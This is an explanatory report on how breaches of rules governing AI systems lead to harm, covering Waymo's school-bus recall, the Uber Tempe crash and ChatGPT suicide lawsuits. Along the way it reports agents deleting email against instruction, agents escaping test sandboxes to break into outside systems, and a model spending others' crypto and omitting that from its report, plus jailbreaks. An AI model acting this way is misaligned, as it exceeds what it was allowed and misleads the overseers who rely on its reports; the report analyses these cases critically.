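# When the rules governing an AI system are broken: the damage that follows and how it grows when lives are at stake

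## The rules that govern an AI system and what breaking one means

An AI system may be a chatbot, a face-recognition program, the driver-assistance software in a car, or an agent, which is a program that carries out a task of many steps with little supervision. A governing rule is any requirement that limits what an AI system, or the people running it, may do. A breach is an act or omission that breaks such a rule. A breach can cause financial loss, damage to health or death, but some breaches cause no harm, and serious harm sometimes happens when no rule has been broken.

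Four parties can commit a breach: the system itself, the developer that trained the model at its core, the operator that puts the model to work, and the user. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that OpenAI builds for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the operator, and the insurer's customers are the users. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is developer and operator at once. (Hoffmann's own word for the operator is "deployer". OpenAI, confusingly, says "developer" for the businesses that build on its models.)

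### Five kinds of rule

For some rules, the developer publishes a description of how the model should behave and trains the model towards it. OpenAI's description is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates hard rules, which no operator or user can override, from defaults, which they can. Refusing to help build a bomb is a hard rule, while tone of voice is a default. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's outrank the operator's, and the operator's outrank the user's. OpenAI rearranged the document around five values on 29 October 2026, but thezvi compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged. Anthropic has a "constitution" for its model Claude. One of its hard constraints, highlighted by Fortune (2026), is never to give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Much of the rest consists of broad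 principles, and it is much harder to tell when a model has broken a principle.

An operator's instructions are a second kind of rule. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test in which an operator tells a chatbot to answer every message with a single haiku and nothing else. A user then asks for three haikus to choose from. A reply with three breaks the operator's rule, even if it pleases the user. Users also set limits. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* recounts an example from the revised Model Spec in which an agent arranging a business trip to London may not exceed a $4,000 cap or a 24-hour limit, even where doing so would serve the traveller.

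Technical permissions are settings in the surrounding software that might, for example, let an agent read a mailbox but not delete from it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sorts the actions worth controlling into spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and opening private data.

Human checking procedures require a person to review the system's output before it takes effect. For example, the testing organisation ETS used voice-recognition software on recordings of an English test taken by immigrants to the United Kingdom, to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. When the software flagged a recording, two staff members had to agree before ETS declared the result invalid.

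Finally, some of the rules are laws. Antitrust law, for instance, forbids a dominant online marketplace from exploiting its position to promote its own brands. Hoffmann lists Naver, Coupang and Amazon India among the companies accused of doing this by rigging their search and recommendation algorithms.

### Who broke it?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent started deleting anyway and carried on after she told it to stop. The model had apparently lost her instruction from its working memory while the agent was fitting a large inbox into it. This is an unusually clear case of a system breaking a rule, because the rule was explicit and she had written it herself.

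In other cases, people break the rules. In July 2025, a breach on the developer's side led xAI's chatbot Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments: someone had made an unauthorised change to its system prompt (the standing text that steers a model in every conversation). Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that xAI's risk framework of the following month still described no measures against such changes. Users also break rules, often by getting the system to break one. In a "jailbreak", a user words a request so that the model produces what its developer's policies forbid.

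Blame can also be shared. Meta confirmed in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reported that Meta's spokesperson blamed Irregular, the outside firm involved in the testing, for a misconfiguration that had mistakenly given the model internet access. If that account is right, the people running the test failed to contain the model. But the model then exploited a flaw in a third party's service and altered the company's internal systems, which the misconfiguration alone does not explain.

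### Errors without a rule, and harm without a breach

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted a year's notes and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes the deletion as an accident, and Baude recovered the files from Dropbox. Claude may not have broken any stated rule, since nothing in the account suggests that Baude had told it to leave other files alone, and hardly anyone would think to. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) identifies the general difficulty that users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer the limits from context.

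Researchers define violations in different ways. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) counts a "boundary violation" whenever an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated, and finds violations in 261 of 695 cases. That definition is broad because it depends on what the user had in mind. This report uses "breach" only for cases in which somebody had set a limit through an instruction, a withheld permission, a procedure or a law, and calls the rest errors. By this definition, Yue's agent committed a breach and Baude's made an error. The distinction matters for prevention because a rule has to exist before anyone can enforce it.

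*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which draws at least partly on forum posts, suggests that unclear violations are more common than flagrant ones. It counts 498 instances of agents straying outside the task, 276 of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, and 88 of agents bypassing or disabling a security control.

Harm can also come from a system that works exactly as its makers intended. Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm that fitted shifts to predicted store traffic, which left staff with unpredictable hours and unstable incomes. Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire. By Hoffmann's account, it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier level, and officers took longer to reach people who had called 911. Neither case, as Hoffmann tells it, depends on a broken rule. The ETS case suggests that a procedure can also fail while everyone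 follows it. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Anyone should have seen from that rate that something was wrong with the software, but reviewers still classified more than half of the flagged tests as invalid. The procedure required two people to agree, and as far as the account goes, two people did.

An AI system can also break a rule without causing damage. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an OpenAI research model that needed test coins for a programming task in June 2026 and could not get them from the usual source. It searched for wallets with publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough coins, and spent them. The coins had no monetary value, so there was no material loss, and an evaluation that looked only for damage would have missed the episode. OpenAI still treated it as a failure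 because the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of getting the owner's permission. The model's final report also left out where the coins had come from.

### A written rule is not an enforced one

All five kinds of rule can be written down, but they differ greatly in how they affect the chance of a forbidden act.

Training a model to observe a limit makes it less likely to break that limit. Guo and Wolfe put 596 prompts to a series of OpenAI models and had an automated grader judge whether each reply followed the Model Spec. The older GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. They rightly warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts cover style as well as safety, so a failure may be trivial, such as including an extra haiku. On the other hand, the prompts were simple and everyday, with no trickery.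 OpenAI gives several reasons why models don't always follow the Model Spec. Training lags behind changes to the document and cannot cover every situation. A model may also produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

Written instructions to agents have the same weakness. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and ran them with four models in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. They left the forbidden action technically possible, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to do so. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 10.5% for the best combination of model and software and 26.6% for the worst, and setting the models to reason for longer made almost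 no difference overall. In *SNARE* (2026), a separate benchmark for coding agents, the figure was 19.51% of harmless tasks. The match means little, because both sets of tasks recreate situations known or designed to lead agents to overstep. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary work.

An agent cannot perform an act if it lacks the permission the act requires. Yue's agent could delete her mail, and only a written instruction stood in the way. Had she given it read-only access, forgetting the instruction would not have mattered. But a simple permission is either on or off, while people want rules like "delete the promotions, but ask me first". Withholding permission also works only while the barrier holds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation got around the restrictions that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tom's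 Guide reports from OpenAI's findings that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines.

The law mostly acts after a rule has been broken. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive, and many recipients lost hours although their needs had not changed. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software, which had miscalculated for more than 19% of beneficiaries. The lawsuit exposed the error, but people had already gone without care. Fear of a lawsuit may prevent some breaches, and some regulation provides for documents to be submitted early. Under a voluntary code attached to the European Union's AI Act, Chan notes, developers submit their model specifications to the EU's AI Office.

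### Direct and consequential damage

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to book scans, with a rule that patients whom a doctor has marked urgent go first. The system ignores the mark and books one such patient in order of arrival. That is the breach. Her scan takes place six weeks late, and the delay is the direct damage, meaning the immediate loss that the breach causes. In those six weeks a treatable illness goes unnoticed and passes the point at which treatment would have worked. This is consequential damage: further loss that follows from a breach through later events. (Contract law uses the term more narrowly, for a category of indirect loss.)

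For a healthy patient, the same six weeks would have caused only some worry. The consequential damage therefore depends on facts about the patient that are not part of the breach, and nobody can determine it from the software fault alone. The ETS case is similar, whether or not there was a breach. The test-takers first lost an exam result, and the British government then cancelled visas and began deportations on that basis.

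Three more terms describe how bad the damage is or could have been. Exposure is the number of people or uses that a fault can reach. Baude's deleted notes affected one professor, while COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, scored more than 18,000 people in the two years the news organisation ProPublica analysed.

Severity is how bad a harmful event is, measured here mainly by deaths and serious injuries. It is independent of exposure, so a fault that kills one person is more severe than one that annoys millions.

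A near miss is a breach or error that could have injured someone but did not. The hospital case would have been a near miss if a clerk had spotted the urgent mark and rebooked the scan in time. Baude's recovered files do not count, because nobody was going to be hurt.

### Sorting incidents by cause

Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts incidents by which of six mechanisms produced the harm. She derived the mechanisms from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses. The harm is intentional in the top three rows and unintentional in the others.

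| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions | Hateful fake celebrity voices, which users of the forum 4chan made with ElevenLabs' software |
| Attack on the system | An attacker manipulates the system or gets round its safeguards | Jailbreaks |
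| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions, gets worse or gives biased output | Arkansas home care |
| Failure of human oversight | The human supervisor misses the fault or does not overrule the system | ETS voice checks |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in a setting that does not suit it | Starbucks scheduling |

Hoffmann derived the categories from a study of more than 200 incidents and then checked them against a random sample of 200. AI failure was by far the most common, with 89 incidents. In another 48, she could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model lies behind an app or whether someone built it to cause harm. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so the counts do not add up to 200. The database depends on journalists, who write about what is striking, so she suspects that it undercounts integration harm.

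None of these numbers counts breaches. A military targeting system can do the harm its designers intended and stay within the law of armed conflict, and an AI failure is a breach only if the faulty output broke a rule that somebody had set. The scheme, which dates from October 2025, also has no obvious category for the Hugging Face break-in. "Attacks on AI systems" covers attacks against AI systems, not attacks by them. "AI failure" is the nearest fit, although the agents performed well in a narrow sense.

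## How a broken rule leads to harm, step by step

Breaking a rule seldom injures anyone by itself. In the hospital example, the patient also had to be ill, and the wrong booking had to go unnoticed for six weeks. Injury usually requires all five of these conditions: a hazard is present, someone or something breaks the rule that guards against it, the checks miss the breach, a person is exposed to the hazard, and nothing prevents the injury in time.

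One well-documented example involves American school buses and the driverless taxis of Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet. When a school bus stops for children to get on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side. Other traffic has to wait because the children may cross the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, notes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Texas driver breaks the law by failing to stop or failing to remain stopped. Waymo's cars had trouble mostly with remaining stopped.

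| Link in the chain | At a stopped school bus | What can stop the chain here |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard is present | Children are about to cross a road with traffic on it | Keeping the cars off the road at school hours |
| The car breaks the rule | It drives past while the lights flash | Software that recognises the bus and waits; tests of each new version before release |
| The checks miss the breach | A remote worker approves the move, or the company overlooks a pattern of such moves | A clear view of the signals; a rule to stay put when in doubt; monitoring of the fleet |
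| A person is in the way | A child steps into the car's path | A bus driver or crossing guard who holds the children back |
| Nothing intervenes in time | The car does not brake soon enough | Sensors and automatic braking; a child who jumps clear |

The chance of injury is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car illegally passes one stopped bus in 1,000 and no check catches it, that a child is in the way on one such pass in 100, and that the car fails to stop for one such child in ten. One child would then be injured for every million stopped buses. Halving any of the three chances halves the number of injuries. But each chance must be estimated given that the earlier steps have already happened, because one cause can make several steps more likely. Low sun shining into a camera, for example, may cause the car to miss both the bus's flashing lights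 and the child.

A check can come after a breach, as when a company reviews the day's driving, or before it, as when a car needs a person's approval to move. When the check comes first, its failure can cause the breach.

### The defect in the software

Waymo's software already had the rule about school buses. The cars slowed or stopped as they should, but then set off again too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator.

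The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If the software calculates that the car is in such a vehicle's way, it moves the car on. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem, but on 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do next. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as if it were obstructing the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

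Both instructions make sense. A driver should get out of the way of a bus that is trying to move and wait for a bus that is loading children. The software applied the wrong one. The fault came from a change to a third component, the predictions, so testing the school-bus rule on the old version would not have revealed it.

Waymo put the new version on most of its cars in mid-September. The first known case followed on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a citation, and Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. The regulator, NHTSA, learned from the media of an incident in Atlanta on the same date, possibly the same one. A driverless Waymo came out of a side street, stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side. NHTSA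 opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

In October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rising number of illegal passes of school buses and identified the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided on an urgent update outside the normal schedule, which Waymo installed in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the update, avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over waiting for a school bus. According to NHTSA's copy of the report, the defect affected 3,067 vehicles, and all of them received the update. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last installation, and the cars kept driving throughout.

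Waymo filed the recall, number 25E084, on 10 December. By then, every affected car had been running the corrected software for more than three weeks. According to the report, no collisions had occurred, and 12 citations were connected with the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November.

### The stop that Waymo refused

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) was better placed than most districts to notice the problem. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed them illegally.

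On 20 November 2025 the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), in which they counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five had come after 5 November, the day Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. The lawyers concluded that the updates were not working. But the installation ran until 17 November, so Waymo's assurance was premature, and so was the lawyers' conclusion, since some of the five cars may still have had the old version.

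In one of the five cases, a camera recorded a Waymo driving past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The car had broken the rule and no check had stopped it, so this was a near miss only because the student was a few steps further on.

The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. This would have prevented the first step toward harm, a car illegally passing a school bus, during those hours, even if nobody had yet understood the software fault. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those hours or planned to.

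When Waymo announced the recall in early December, it said it believed the software fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. Meeting the demand to suspend service would have been expensive, since it covered more than eight hours of the day, including both rush hours. There is also a safety argument for refusing, because some of Waymo's passengers would have gone by ordinary car instead, and School Transportation News puts illegal passes of Austin's school buses by all drivers at a little over 7,000 a year. Waymo's couple of dozen is far fewer, but the comparison means little without knowing how much of the traffic around those buses was Waymo's.

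In another case, Waymo did restrict its service before it had a fix. According to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026), Waymo limited freeway driving after some of its cars mishandled construction zones, until it could find and address the causes. Part of the problem was again that the software prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of the closed lane. The restriction protected people during the weeks before Waymo knew how to correct the fault, while people around Austin's school buses had no such protection.

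Waymo did accept other help from the district. In early December it brought two cars to a district parking lot for four hours of tests with seven school buses of different makes. School Transportation News quotes Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, as saying that afterwards "they had another two or three violations". A parking lot test can show whether a car recognises the lights on a particular bus, but it is a poor substitute for a five-lane road in the morning rush.

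### A human check that passed the breach on

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier in the middle and a speed limit of 35 mph. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

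According to the NTSB's preliminary account, which may still change, an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, whose staff give driverless cars information or advice from another location: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove on past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed. By then, six vehicles, including the Waymo, had passed the bus. There was no crash.

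The car had stopped correctly and would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was. The human check, which existed to catch the software's mistakes, led it to break the law. Nothing in the account points to the defect Waymo had corrected in November, which made the software move the car on because the car seemed to be in the way.

The agent's reason for answering "No" is not yet known. The question may have contributed, because it asked two things at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and a "No" could refer to either. Four vehicles had also gone past by then, which might make a bus on a video feed look like one that nobody needed to stop for. Both explanations are guesses, and the agent may just have had a bad view.

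Whatever the reason, one wrong word was enough to release the car. A mistaken "No" was far more serious than a mistaken "Yes", because it sent the car past a bus that was loading children, when a mistaken "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting for perhaps a minute. A procedure could account for this by letting a single "Yes" hold the car but requiring more than a single "No" to release it, such as a second opinion or a camera image of the stop arms folded away. A second opinion is no guarantee, as the ETS voice checks showed, but both people would have to make the same mistake for the car to be wrongly released.

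NHTSA had already asked Waymo about this link on 3 December, almost six weeks earlier, in a long list of questions titled *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). In the first question, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the software or a remote worker decides that a car may proceed. The list also covered other points where someone could have stopped the chain, including how Waymo detects stopped buses, how it monitors whether its cars obey the buses' signals, and what kind of incident can lead it to restrict or ground the fleet.

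Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, so a child stepping into the road would have been in danger even without the Waymo. This does not excuse the Waymo's breach, but it shows how unreliable the last safeguards were, since a child who saw one car waiting might well have assumed that the others would wait too.

Two days later another Waymo passed an Austin school bus, this time one on a route for students with special needs.

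### The fix was everywhere, and the violations went on

Austin ISD had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives 23 at the end of the month. So four or five were identified in the eight weeks after the lawyers' letter, compared with about 12 expected at the earlier rate. Schools were closed for part of that time, so the real improvement was smaller. The fix probably reduced the violations but did not end them.

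The update may have failed to fix the defect it targeted, or it may have fixed that defect while the cars had others. The evidence so far favours the second explanation, though not decisively. The last of the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect dates from 14 November, three days before the installation was complete. The violation of 12 January followed an answer from a human. Hafezizadeh said that some of the cars had not stopped for the bus at all, whereas the recall covered cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then moved off. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of those came before 20 August, the new version cannot have caused them.

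An installation rate of 100% therefore shows only that every car received the update, not how many of the causes the update removed. Engineers who find one convincing cause for a run of similar incidents can easily attribute the whole run to it. They can guard against this simply by checking whether the cause fits each incident.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the earlier recall had solved the problem. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the filing's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date", which was 17 November 2025. The query replaces the investigation that began with the Atlanta incident. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), on the unsigned blog Bot Mutiny, gives the query's number as RQ26006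 and says the filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential. A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed. This one was still open in mid-November 2026.

A majority of the incidents came after the fix, which may be less bad than it sounds. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If the cars had kept breaking the rule at the same rate, well over three quarters of the incidents would have come after the fix, so a bare majority would mean that the rate had fallen a long way. Outsiders cannot tell how far it fell without the confidential totals and the number of miles driven in each period. They can tell that it did not fall to zero, although Waymo had led the school district to expect that it would.

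Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026", The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging if true, but the count is Waymo's own and covers part of the summer holiday, when few school buses run. It also leaves out violations that drew no citation. A citation requires a camera or a police officer, and the first known case of the defect, in September 2025, did not lead to one.

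### How much comfort to take from the absence of injuries

No one is known to have been injured in any of these passes. In the recall report, Waymo argued that the danger was limited because the sensors that detect and avoid people remained "fully functional" while a car drove past a bus. This is a serious argument, because the last safeguard against injury would still have been working. A robotaxi has sensors covering every direction and can't be distracted by a phone, so it may well avoid people better than the average driver. But even a car that detects someone can't always stop in time. In Santa Monica that same January, away from any school bus, a child ran out from behind a parked car, and a Waymo detected her and braked hard but still hit her, causing minor injuries.

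Waymo's record of illegally passing school buses is too short to establish how dangerous the passes are. Austin and Atlanta had together reported about 33 by the end of January 2026, none of which injured a child. If each pass had a 9% chance of injuring a child, 33 in a row would still be harmless about one time in 20, so by the usual statistical standard this record rules out only a risk above 9%. The true risk must be far lower, because at 9% the 7,000 illegal passes a year in Austin would injure more than 600 children, and people would have noticed. But that conclusion rests on long experience with human drivers. Waymo's own record adds little to it and cannot show that a driverless car is as quick as a person to expect a child to appear from behind a bus.

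Near misses are more informative than the injury count because they show how many of the steps leading to harm had already happened. The student who was still in the road, whose case is recorded in a lawyer's letter, might have died if the timing had differed by a few seconds. The NTSB's account of the East Oltorf Street incident does not place any child in the car's path. Each incident adds one violation to the district's total, and neither appears in a count of collisions.

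In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure needed to calculate the rate of violations. It also asked whether the car had detected a potential collision in each incident, which would distinguish the close calls from the other incidents.

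## Deaths linked to AI systems so far

People have died in incidents involving AI systems, though nobody was hurt in the school bus incidents in Austin and Atlanta. To link a death to a breach, an investigator has to establish that someone or something broke a rule and that the victim would probably have lived if the rule had been followed. For many of the deaths in lists of AI incidents, nobody has established either.

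### What the incident databases contain

For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases in April 2025 for incidents in which an AI system had killed someone or could have. Two were the AI Incident Database, which Hoffmann also used, and the AIAAIC Repository, which is similar but also accepts incidents involving non-AI software. He searched both for words such as "fatal" and "suicide". The third, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses AI to find incidents in news articles. He searched it for incidents graded "death". He sorted the results into five categories.

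| Category | How someone can die | Example in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | A machine injures a person physically | Crashes of Tesla cars |
| Essential services | Software misdirects care, welfare or policing | A ranking of patients waiting for a liver transplant |
| Hazardous guidance | A person follows unsafe advice | Drivers who died following a navigation app |
| Algorithmic recommendations | A platform promotes harmful content | Accidents and suicides allegedly influenced by TikTok or Instagram |
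| Conversational agents | A chatbot that acts as a companion encourages violence or self-harm | A man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II |

Robots were by far the largest category, with more than 50 incidents. Well over 30 of these were fatal crashes of self-driving cars or cars with driver assistance, and about 15 involved robotic weapons or other military uses of AI.

These counts overstate AI's role in the deaths. Many industrial robots follow a fixed program, and a human surgeon steers a surgical robot from a console. Most of the car crashes involved Teslas, but it is often unclear whether Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. In almost all the military cases, a person decided to fire. Tuovinen names two possible exceptions: an attack by Kargu-2 drones in Libya and Russia's use of KUB-BLA drones in Ukraine.

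The other categories have the opposite problem, because the software is often present but only loosely linked to a death. In one incident, Chicago police killed a teenager in an operation that involved ShotSpotter, the gunfire detector. Even if the alert was wrong, the death also depended on an officer's decision. Most reports of hazardous advice from generative AI describe no injury, only advice that could have killed someone who followed it.

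Tuovinen did all the sorting himself and calls the results tentative. A second person might well have drawn the categories differently. The survey found only two suicides that people suspected a chatbot of causing, but that count is already out of date because the lawsuits against OpenAI came later.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo struck and killed her. Uber had fitted the car with experimental self-driving software and was testing it with an employee in the driver's seat. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

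The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left plenty of time to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was coming, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. The Volvo's built-in automatic braking might have helped, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving.

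That left only the employee to prevent the crash. Uber's rules forbade her to use a phone while the car was moving, but she spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked back up only about a second before the impact. Uber had put two people in each test car until the previous autumn.

The clearest breach was therefore the operator's, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Uber's failure to counter people's well-known tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The software's failure to recognise Herzberg is better described as an error than a breach, since nobody had given it a rule for people who cross in the middle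 of a block.

The link between the breach and the death is about as firm as such links get. The collision plainly killed the pedestrian, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided it or at least reduced its force. But a second employee, working automatic brakes or software that retained her position from a second earlier might equally have prevented the death. A database that records one death and one AI system leaves out these other factors. Only the operator was held criminally responsible. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. That seems lopsided, given how much of the danger came from the company's design choices.

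### Suicides after conversations with ChatGPT

Researchers and courts have to rely on what a person wrote and what others remember to reconstruct why that person died by suicide. No sensor log can establish this, and several causes usually act together.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Raine had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. The model involved was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged those thoughts and gave him information about methods. Their lawyers also say they will prove that OpenAI rushed the product to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT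 encouraged their son to kill himself*).

#### The change in OpenAI's rules

OpenAI had changed its written rules on suicide shortly before that release. Guidelines from July 2022, quoted by TIME, required the model to refuse such conversations with a reply such as "I can't answer that". The first edition of the Model Spec, in May 2024, replaced this with a rule that the model "should not change or quit the conversation". Futurism quotes more of the passage, which required the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources where appropriate. The model was also forbidden to encourage self-harm.

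The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI had intentionally relaxed its safeguards to "prioritize engagement". That may be right, but the change has a more charitable explanation. A bare refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, while a conversation offers a chance to point them towards help. However, this approach depends on the model staying careful for the whole conversation, which is much harder to get right than a refusal. The Raines want the court to order a partial return to refusals. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the measures in their suit include automatically ending any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm, along with age checks and parental controls.

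It is also uncertain whether the new rule shaped GPT-4o at its release. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its *Model Spec* (2024) that it had not yet used the document in its current form for training, although parts drew on guidance it had used before. OpenAI's internal records, unlike the publication date alone, could show whether the passage on suicide was one of those parts.

In October 2025, the Raines filed an amended complaint alleging that OpenAI weakened the rules again two months before Adam's death, when a revised Model Spec removed suicide and self-harm from a list of disallowed content (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says*, 2025).

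If the chatbot encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, it broke the Model Spec's ban on encouraging self-harm. If OpenAI released the product without reasonable care, it broke the law, even if its own rules allowed the release. OpenAI says Adam was the one who broke the rules.

#### OpenAI's denial

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also argued Adam had broken the terms of use, which forbid asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. Edelson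 replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to act.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, though a person already at risk may also be easier to harm. The 100 referrals are harder to interpret, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do damage in the next. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations (News, *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man*, 2025), but this does not establish what happened in Adam's case. The chat logs are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's choice of excerpts.

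Whatever a court decides, the terms-of-use argument is weak on safety grounds, because a contract clause is unlikely to restrain a suicidal teenager. OpenAI also clearly expected conversations about suicide, since it had written instructions for how the model should handle them.

#### The Carrier complaint

In June 2026 a Canadian mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in California over the death of her daughter Alice, as Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reported. Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died in July 2025. The *Complaint*, filed by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and two other firms, alleges that she expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times in 18 months, and that OpenAI never alerted anyone or ended a conversation.

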